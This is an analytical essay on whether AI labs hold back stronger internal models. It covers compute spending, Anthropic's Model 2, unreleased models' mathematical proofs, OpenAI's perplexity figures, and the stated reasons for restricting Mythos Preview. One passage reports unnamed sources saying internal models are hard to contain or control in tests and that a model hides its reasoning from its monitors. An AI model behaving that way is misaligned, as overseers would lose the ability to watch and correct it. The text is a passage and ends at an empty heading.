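*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares research budgets with the estimated cost of the runs that produced released models. Those runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, tests of ideas that might not work, and models that were never released. A lab can therefore use nine-tenths of its research computing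 on things the public never sees without holding back anything it could sell, so the last column should not be read as spending on secret models.

These are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu warn that shares of computation may differ. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, because researchers stop to fix bugs or wait for results.

If a lab began to rely heavily on an internal model, its research costs would probably grow faster than its serving costs, without a larger training run to explain the difference. According to Anthropic's accounts, its serving costs rose about 2.3 times between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the computing it used for training, research and internal work rose about five times. But larger training runs or more experiments would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic doesn't report internal use separately.

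Running an internal model may take only a small part of a company's computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a leading company that has automated much of its research. Running the AI researchers takes only 5 to 10% of the company's computing, while the experiments they order take 35% and synthetic data another 20%. The forecast could be badly wrong, but the reasoning is plausible. When a model designs experiments, most of the resulting work runs on other chips, and an experiment needs the same amount of computing whoever designed it. Heavy internal use also requires monitoring, and OpenAI puts the computing for this at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored.

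### Looking for one model in the totals

Suppose Anthropic's staff ran a withheld model that used a hypothetical $100 million of computing a month. Over the first half of 2026, that would total $600 million, or about a tenth of what the company spent on training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware gives only an upper limit of $640 million for the cost of free access to Claude in the same period, so the uncertainty about free users is larger than the withheld model's entire cost would be.

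A computing bill also reflects all the capacity a company rents, whether or not the company uses it. Anthropic records the expense as capacity becomes available, and its spending did not rise and fall with demand. A lab that stopped all training for 11 days would still pay for the chips, so the halt might not appear in its accounts.

Outsiders can't estimate precisely how much computing went into a model, even when it has been on sale and they know roughly where the developer trained it. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes between 40,000 and 100,000 chips, running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and the high ones about $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range is wide enough that it could conceal the cost of another model.

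Estimates of whole fleets are no more precise. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of between 842,000 and 1,717,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That range is wider than its estimate for the entire fleet of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. For Google and Meta, it is also unclear how much of the parent company's computing goes to its AI lab. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the share at about half, but this is only a first-pass guess. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in electrical power, which grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, but these figures don't show what the company runs.

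OpenAI trained Astra on its more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. A run of that size might show up in the site's power use, but that wouldn't show which model was training or whether OpenAI meant to release it. Some sites also host several companies. In May 2026, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting out capacity there and at the original Colossus to Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month once the capacity had ramped up. Anthropic also spreads its work over four families of chips from several suppliers.

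Computing figures are more useful for checking a lab's claim that it can't serve a model. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, so each dollar of that computing brought in almost $7. Although it had more demand than it could meet, it put about two-thirds of its computing into training, research and internal use. An extra dollar of serving might have earned less than the average, and a lab that stopped training new models would soon have little to sell. But the way Anthropic divides its computing makes its shortage of chips for customers at least partly its own choice.

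## What is known about models that stay inside the lab

Computing totals are too coarse to reveal a single unreleased model, so outsiders depend on what a company or its staff choose to tell them. They know the most about Anthropic's Model 2, because the company described it in its August 14, 2026 risk report and METR later saw internal data on it.

### Model 2

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes Anthropic as calling the model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic also said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier in the year. Staff were using the model heavily for coding and data generation. Axios quotes the company as saying "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally", which does not rule out a later release.

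Two published measurements compare Model 2 with its predecessors. One is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, and its scores can't be compared with Epoch's public ones. Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which thezvi converts to about a month of progress. The conversion depends on the trend used. Anthropic's models gained about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, and at that rate a gain of 1.5 points takes 40 days. At 29 points a year, a later estimate of the trend, it takes 19 days.

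The other measurement comes from a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. These scores don't measure the share of researchers that Anthropic could replace. About two weeks after disclosing Model 2, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and judged Fable 5.1 "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, which is odd. Either training reduced its research skill, or scores can vary by four or five points for reasons that have little to do with skill. It therefore seems safer to credit Model 2 with an 8-point lead over Mythos Preview than with a 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5.

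*Anthropic Releases August 2026 Risk Report* (Internet Info Agency, 2026), a weaker source, calls the gains modest. It reports that Model 2 beat Mythos 5 in many categories of an internal benchmark, CoBench v2, which may or may not be the same test.

Model 2 was therefore slightly ahead in general and further ahead at AI research. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give it a broad set of skills, given what it was for, and that the index understates how useful it was to staff.

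### Did Anthropic withhold it?

Anthropic called Model 2 a routine exploratory model. Mowshowitz suggested it might instead be highly specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other developers. He adds that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5, which points towards Anthropic holding a stronger model back, presumably because it would lose fewer sales by doing so.

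The two measurements fit the first of these reasons well. A model specialised for AI research should gain a lot on the researcher test and little on a general index, and Model 2 did. But this is also the kind of model a lab would least like its rivals to have, so the same scores fit a strategic motive. Anthropic already sold Fable with safeguards against frontier AI development. If rivals were its only worry and it trusted those safeguards, it could have sold Model 2 with them too.

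Some secondary reports gave safety as the reason. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, says Anthropic kept Model 2 from the public because of concerns over misalignment and cybersecurity. Axios and thezvi quote no company statement that makes that connection. In the report that the entry summarises, Anthropic did raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The entry seems to have merged this change with the news about Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports the two separately and gives no reason for the decision on Model 2.

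In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered three recent internal models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. This supports Anthropic's claim that it trains such models routinely, although Models 3 and 4 could still go on sale. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022, which may be the one that an employee reportedly compared to ChatGPT months before ChatGPT came out.

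The July date means Model 2 was at most about six weeks old when Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic's staff also had Mythos Preview for about six weeks before its announcement, so in August the wait was not evidence of withholding. Only the statement about release plans made Model 2 unusual then. By late November the wait was around four months, which is long for a lab that releases new models this often.

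Model 2 clearly meets the first two conditions for withholding, since it exists and Anthropic knows roughly what it can do. It probably meets the third, because a model that staff use heavily must run reliably enough to serve, though Anthropic might first have to build safeguards for public use. The fourth is harder to judge. The word "exploratory" describes why Anthropic trained the model, but a company can change its plans when an experiment turns out better than its best product. If managers saw the scores, considered a release and refused, they withheld Model 2, but if nobody reopened the question because a better successor was coming, it was a finished experiment.

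A dated record of that discussion would help a lot in deciding the case. It would also help to know how much work a public version needed, whether Anthropic would sell the model if nobody could copy it, and how Model 2 compares with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and whatever else Anthropic has released since August. If one of those releases does as well on the researcher test, Anthropic withheld very little, and only for a few weeks. The available evidence, mainly the model's small general lead, suggests that the most likely explanation is a research variant that nobody planned to sell.

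### Mathematics from unreleased models

Labs also reveal unreleased models by publishing the models' results. Mathematics suits this because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that produced it.

OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and published the solutions. Three former medallists graded them for OpenAI, not the olympiad's own markers. The problems have known answers, so the solutions were fairly easy to check, and few people doubted that the proofs were right. The only evidence for the test conditions, such as the time limit and the absence of outside tools, is OpenAI's own account.

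In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a much larger result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many people found the solution credible, though it had no formal recognition yet. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and ran 10,000 AI agents on the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close. One rival, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said OpenAI had used the same approach that he and Levent Alpöge were pursuing with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, but the company strongly denies this.

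The following month OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that confirming the solutions could take some time. Mathematicians will have to work through the manuscripts to establish how many of the 722 are correct and new.

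Alpöge, who also works for Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he posted a four-page note and about 175,000 files of Lean code. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, adds that Alpöge had not written a formal paper and that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said he had steered the research towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end.

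The announcement did not name the version of Claude. Mills reported in Axios four days later that it was an unreleased research version. Anthropic took no part in the announcement, and in August it had said that it didn't expect the methods Claude was using to lead to a proof. If the proof holds, the company badly misjudged its own model only three months earlier. Alpöge texted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the solution on the Sunday before the announcement, and suggests that he waited for the company's share launch on Thursday before publishing.

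The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported on November 21 that outside experts had not yet reviewed the proof. An independent project had begun running the Lean files the day before. Even if the files run without errors, human experts must still confirm that the code states the Riemann hypothesis correctly and contains no hidden extra assumptions. Engadget reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was nevertheless "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right. The Clay institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize.

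### From a proof to a product

A correct proof of a famous conjecture is strong evidence that a model can sometimes do first-rate mathematics. It doesn't show how often, because a mathematician with a proof checker can discard every failed attempt. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a certain problem on each independent attempt. If a company makes 10,000 attempts and a checker catches every wrong answer, the company can expect about ten correct proofs and is almost certain to get at least one. A customer who asks the same model once has a 0.1% chance of getting a correct proof, so the company and the customer could both describe the model accurately and still disagree widely about how capable it is.

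Most paid work has no automatic checker like Lean. An accountant or a doctor can't easily identify and discard 9,990 wrong answers, so a product needs to be right most of the time and to fail in ways its users notice. A mathematical result is not evidence that a model meets this standard, refuses to help with weapons, stays within its permissions during long tasks, or costs a sensible amount to run.

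The human share of the work is also hard to separate from the model's. Alpöge is a specialist who chose the direction, and someone with the same model but less knowledge might have failed. With OpenAI's 10,000 agents, it is similarly hard to separate the model's contribution from that of the computing budget. If a lab spends millions of dollars on computing for one question, the answer depends on both, and releasing the model wouldn't give the public the budget.

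A published proof shows outsiders that the capability exists and that the developer knows about it, but not whether the developer could offer the model or why it hasn't. In 2025, Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI didn't plan to release a model with the olympiad model's ability for many months.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released figures that compare an unreleased model with its products on the same scale. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI developers track how well their models predict text before any post-training and agree on common limits based partly on that measure.

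A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average surprise at the token that actually comes:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the log-perplexity is 0.92. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.5. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.5 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

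OpenAI measured 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that the company associates with each level. The third column below assumes natural logarithms, which are usual, and uses the geometric mean:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Associated ability |
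|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

These small differences compound over a long text. A model at 0.76 gives a 1,000-token file e¹⁵⁰ (about 10⁶⁵) times the probability that a model at 0.91 gives it.

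OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year before the upgrade to the model at 0.76. Solutions to long-standing questions then began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki stressed that it had not been obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, and said OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

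Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reproduces the plot, which runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by an unnamed internal model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. The scores then improve sharply up to GPT-6.2, with a further gap to the internal model. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that scores improved by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. They leave the internal model out of this calculation.

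That last gap is hard to convert into months. A hypothetical gap of 0.02 would equal six or seven weeks of progress at the recent rate, but 11 months at the earlier rate. The dates may not be comparable either. According to Raschka's caption, the plot uses release or evaluation dates, and a company can evaluate a base model long before it sells anything built on it. An internal model can therefore appear on the plot at an earlier stage of development than the released ones did, which would make progress towards it look faster than it was.

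Nobody has confirmed which model scored 0.76. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw guesses from the labels that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. gw explains the acceleration by saying that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research produced results all at once in the model code-named Spud, followed by several larger runs. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. If these explanations are right, the steep line isn't evidence of a secret stock of better models.

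Perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure of capability, some of which OpenAI's post lists, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to tasks, and its lowest achievable value is unknown. Step-by-step reasoning also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. GPT-5.2 was far more useful than GPT-4 despite a similar score. This is a serious problem when comparing released and unreleased models, because a lab could have two models with identical perplexity and sell the one with weaker post-training.

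Labs also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models each have a total surprise of 270 units on the same file. The one that splits the file into 300 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.90, while the one that uses 250 longer tokens scores 1.08. OpenAI changed its method with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures aren't corrected for this. If the newer method uses fewer tokens for the same code, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could hide some progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small.

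Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no comparable figures are available from other labs, so the disclosure can't show how Anthropic's internal models compare with OpenAI's. Pachocki acknowledged that the disclosure gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. That makes it more credible than a press statement, though OpenAI also stands to gain if the industry adopts a measure on which it has just improved quickly.

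### The staff who doubt their models can be released

Mills's Axios report appeared two days later and made the strongest claims so far about the labs' unreleased models. More than two dozen unnamed sources told her that these models are "far more powerful" than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believe the companies can release the models safely.

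Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, and they are hard to dismiss as a few disgruntled employees. Their accounts are good evidence that the companies are seriously debating whether to release future models, because people who take part in a debate can report that it is happening even if they are wrong about the models. Neither company denied it in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

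The sources are weaker evidence about how many employees agree with them. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, and some who spoke about those debates work outside the companies. "Many employees" could mean most of the research staff or a worried minority, and worried people have more reason to call a journalist. Their accounts also may not be independent. Twenty people who had read the same alarming test result in the same internal channel would all be repeating one observation.

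The report doesn't name any test that a model failed or give any scores, so outsiders can't check the claim that the models are "far more powerful". The allegation that a model hides its reasoning from its monitors is specific and serious, but a lab could see that behaviour in an early checkpoint and train it away before release, as Anthropic has done with other faults.

Some lab staff also fear that executives will choose profit over safety. This is weak evidence against the idea that the labs have already decided to withhold their best models, since people rarely worry about a release they believe the company has ruled out.

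### How large is the gap?

Published estimates of the public-internal gap range from a few weeks to several releases, largely because they measure different things. Nearly all of them concern Anthropic:

| Source | Comparison | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| dprkay | Two internal models against public models with the same dates, on the AECI | 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks |
| thezvi | Model 2 against Mythos 5, on the AECI | 1.5 points, or about a month |
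| thezvi | Model 2 against Mythos 5, for internal purposes | Multiple releases, presumably |
| The Indian Express | Best internal model against Mythos 5, by employees' own estimates of their productivity | About 12 times against about 6 |
| Mills | Unreleased against released models at Anthropic and OpenAI | "Far more powerful" |

The smallest figure comes from another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), who redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform*. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, which dprkay takes to mean that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If so, most of what these two internal models could do was already available in products Anthropic was selling.

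The employees' estimates suggest a much larger gap, but they come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR found them hard to interpret. METR itself estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The employees' estimates are probably too high, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help. If staff really are 12 times as productive, something else must be holding the research back.

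Commentators also disagree about whether AI progress looks different when internal models are counted. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that from public models alone one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same speed, but that METR's data on internal models rules this out. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks the acceleration is visible only when internal models are included. The blogger nostalgebraist disagrees in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), arguing that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, that Epoch's public index shows this, and that OpenAI went through the same change a year earlier when it began training reasoning models.

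The estimates support nostalgebraist on this narrow point. According to Mowshowitz, including the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, and METR's range for the second figure is 1.5 to 2.8. A large hidden lead should have raised the estimate by more.

Naam gives a different reason for doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he finds that it completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. OpenAI's staff certainly use unreleased models, and if the data include that use, any leap in the lab's best models had not yet made much difference to its own work. The data might not cover a very recent model, or one that only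 a small team can use.

The small estimates are also incomplete. They rest on Model 2 and an early Model 3, while Anthropic finished training Model 4 in September or October. Dprkay thinks Model 4 belongs to the Mythos family, partly because it scores so well, but doesn't pair it with a public model. METR may know more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic therefore openly admits that it withholds information to protect its lead, or at least to avoid speeding up others. This doesn't show that it withholds models for the same reason, but the redactions mean that the published evidence could understate the gap.

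A comparison of models also leaves out how much computing each side uses. Wildeford guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times more computing than the public does. The figure is rough, but the Navier–Stokes work makes a large gap plausible. Buckmaster and Alpöge were apparently taking the right approach, using Codex, which anyone can buy, and Claude, though Alpöge may have had versions of Claude that outsiders didn't. OpenAI then ran 10,000 agents on the problem and announced a solution first.

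## Testing the stated reasons for restricted and cancelled releases

Anthropic never explained in any detail why it kept Model 2 to itself. In other cases a developer did give a reason for restricting or cancelling a release, and outsiders can compare that reason with what the company did next. The same four questions help each time:

1. Did the developer give its reason before it decided, or only afterwards?
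2. Did it name a condition for release?
3. Did it release the model once it had met the condition?
4. Which other explanation fits the same facts?

The timing of a stated reason matters because a company can always find a respectable one for a decision it has already made. Outsiders seldom know when managers decided, so they usually have to use the date of the announcement instead. A stated condition for release helps expose a false reason, because a lab that meets the condition and still doesn't release the model was waiting for something else. Even a true reason may have played only a small part in the decision, so the other explanations need checking too.

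### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). The company published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. This was unusual, as researchers at the time often published their models along with their papers.

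OpenAI gave the reason when it announced the decision. It named no condition for release and promised only to discuss the policy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and a desire for publicity explains the February decision about as well as fear of misuse does. It explains the following nine months less well, since a company that only wanted attention had no need to release the model in four steps and study the effects. OpenAI may also have released the full model in November because withholding it protected very little after two researchers published their own copy in August. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 and lost no sales by waiting, so its restraint is weaker evidence of sincerity than the same restraint would be today.

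### What Anthropic planned before the Mythos announcement

Claude Mythos Preview is an unusually well-documented case because a mistake exposed Anthropic's reasons before the company was ready to give them. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that anyone could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files from the system behind Anthropic's blog, which made uploads public by default. One file was a draft announcement that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Anthropic planned to give access first to organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own code before attackers had anything similar.

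The draft also gave cost as a reason for waiting. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes it as calling the model "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic wrote that it was working to make the model much more efficient before any general release. Both the danger and the cost were therefore on record on March 26, twelve days before the official announcement.

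The draft is weaker evidence of Anthropic's private thinking than a leaked email would be. Anthropic wrote it for publication and would have given a presentable reason whatever the real one was. The remark about cost is more convincing than the warning about hackers, because a company gains little by telling customers that its new product is expensive.

Anthropic's plan seems to have become stricter during those twelve days. According to The Decoder, the drafts said that access through the API, which lets other companies' software use a model, would expand gradually after the first group of customers. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make this model generally available. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* quotes Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, who called the feedback from the earlier testing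 "overwhelmingly clear". Anthropic decided on the restricted launch after that feedback.

Graham also told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. This is hard to reconcile with the system card, in which Anthropic writes that the model's large increase in capabilities led it to decide against general availability. Giving that reason suggests that a general release had been planned. The two statements could both be true if Anthropic had always intended to release a later, cheaper version to the public and waited for the test results before deciding what to do with this one.

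The remark bears on how much money the decision cost Anthropic. If Anthropic cancelled a finished product that was ready for sale, it gave up a lot of money for safety. If it had always planned for the public version to be a later model, it gave up much less, and the April announcement partly described the existing schedule.

### The findings and the partners

Some of the cyber findings were specific enough for outsiders to check. Axios reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The maintainers of both systems can confirm whether those flaws existed. Outsiders can't as easily check Anthropic's figure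 that the model reproduced a flaw and wrote a working attack on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases.

The previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in open-source software. Both figures given for Mythos Preview are far higher. Graham spoke of "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that the model could find, while Anthropic claims on its *Project Glasswing* page that it has found thousands of zero-days so far. Graham may have been including less serious flaws or ones the model hadn't yet found.

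Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. These arrangements are roughly what one would expect from a company that feared hackers and wanted to give defenders a head start.

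The choice of partners is also evidence against a strategic motive. Google, which sells the competing Gemini models, was one of the eleven partners, and it also offered Mythos Preview to participants through its cloud service. A lab that mainly wanted to hide its best model from rivals would be unlikely to start by giving it to one of the largest. Restricting use to cybersecurity reduced the risk that Google would learn how to build a better model, but a lab worried about that could have left Google out.

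OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion about its own technology. A source told Axios in April that the company was finishing a comparable model and would offer it only to a few companies through an existing programme for security work. When two competitors restrict similar models at the same time, they are more likely to have found a real problem than when only one does, although OpenAI may have been copying successful marketing.

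### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic said it needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs before users could safely deploy models of Mythos's class at scale, which was its eventual goal. It planned to try new safeguards on a coming Opus model first, because mistakes with a weaker model would do less damage. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted this explanation and found the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

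On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project, and reported that the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws. It also said that Anthropic would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse before making Mythos-level capabilities generally available, and that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale one week later.

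Anthropic's two statements concern different things, so they don't show that it hurriedly abandoned its condition. The June 2 post was about giving everyone the cyber capabilities, which requires a safeguard that can tell a defender's request from an attacker's, although the two may be nearly identical. Fable 5 avoids this problem by passing cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The filter this requires is much easier to build, because it can turn away honest security researchers instead of having to recognise them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 treats some requests about biology, chemistry and copying the model in the same way.

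The web and desktop apps show a notice when another model has answered, but API requests to Fable 5 do not fall back to another model by default. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to set off the safeguards over time.

Anthropic found Mythos 5 modestly stronger on cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5. So in June Anthropic sold the public a model that, without its safeguards, was slightly more dangerous than the one it had refused to sell in April. Only the safeguards had improved, which is the change Anthropic had said it was waiting for.

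Anthropic therefore met its condition for selling Fable 5 but not for selling the model's cyber abilities, so it is misleading to call those abilities "released". Only trusted partners got Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards. Penn said Anthropic was working on a more standard programme for vetted users but gave no clear timeline.

The nine-week gap between the two announcements is also some evidence against strategic withholding. Anthropic claimed that Fable 5 outscored OpenAI's and Google's models on every benchmark it reported. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos-class models from the public in April to stay ahead, it would have had little reason to start selling one in June while it was still ahead.

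### Was Mythos Preview too expensive to serve?

Serving cost is the rival explanation with the best evidence. Anthropic wrote in the drafts that the model must become more efficient before a general release, and the drop in price from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 is consistent with that. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!* gives $10 and $50 for Fable 5, which is 60% less. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, so Mythos Preview cost five times as much as they did.

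A job with a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output would therefore have cost $50 on Mythos Preview, $20 on Fable 5 and $10 on Opus. Many customers would pay $20 for work that a cheaper model can't do, and fewer would pay $50. If Anthropic's own costs fell in proportion to these prices, a general release in June made much more commercial sense than one in April.

Prices don't necessarily reflect costs, though. Anthropic may have charged partners a high price because it was covering the first $100 million itself. It may also have accepted a smaller profit on Fable 5 to win customers.

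Cost also doesn't explain the form of the restriction. A company with an expensive model can sell it at a high price to anyone who will pay, or limit how much each customer uses. Anthropic instead chose customers by the software they maintained and allowed them to use the model only for security. The June releases are clearer evidence, because Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everybody and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners, even though the two have the same weights and should cost about the same to run.

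Cost and danger were most plausibly both reasons not to sell Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic emphasised the danger in public, probably sincerely. It might also have delayed a harmless model of the same price by some weeks, but it would have had no reason to limit that model to security work.

### Was it publicity?

Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares, and The Decoder expected them to time their strongest models around those sales. A model considered too powerful to sell is also good publicity for the company that built it. The leaked files gave some support to this suspicion of commercial motives. According to Nolan, Anthropic had planned an invitation-only retreat at an English manor, where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. This plan suggests that Anthropic saw the secrecy of its models as a way to attract customers.

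But a need for publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the restriction. Anthropic could have warned the world about Mythos in April, started selling it a week later, and got much the same headlines. And the alarm probably did not help the share price. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about disaster, although another investor found the company's warnings credible and valued its candour.

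Anthropic's behaviour closer to the listing also counts against this explanation. If the restrictions were meant to impress investors, the company should have kept them tight until it sold its shares. But in September, when Axios expected the prospectus within about a week, Anthropic loosened the safeguards and advertised that customers would run into them less often.

Anthropic probably restricted the model for good reasons and then publicized the restriction as much as it could, as most companies would. The evidence doesn't count against this version of the publicity theory.

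### The block on building AI

Hacking is much less relevant to Fable 5's safeguard against frontier AI development, which covers work such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up training across many machines and designing AI chips. Anthropic says it worries about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It raised this concern in its February risk report, four months before the restriction.

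This safeguard does as well as the cyber classifiers on the first question but worse on the others. Anthropic named no condition under which it would lift the block, so outsiders have no release to wait for. A commercial motive would also explain every detail of the block. The company's terms already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude, and the classifiers enforce a rule that any business would want to enforce. Anthropic remains uncertain how severe the risk from faster AI development is.

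The same product therefore contains one withheld capability whose official reason survives testing quite well and another whose official reason nobody can test.

### The government's order in June

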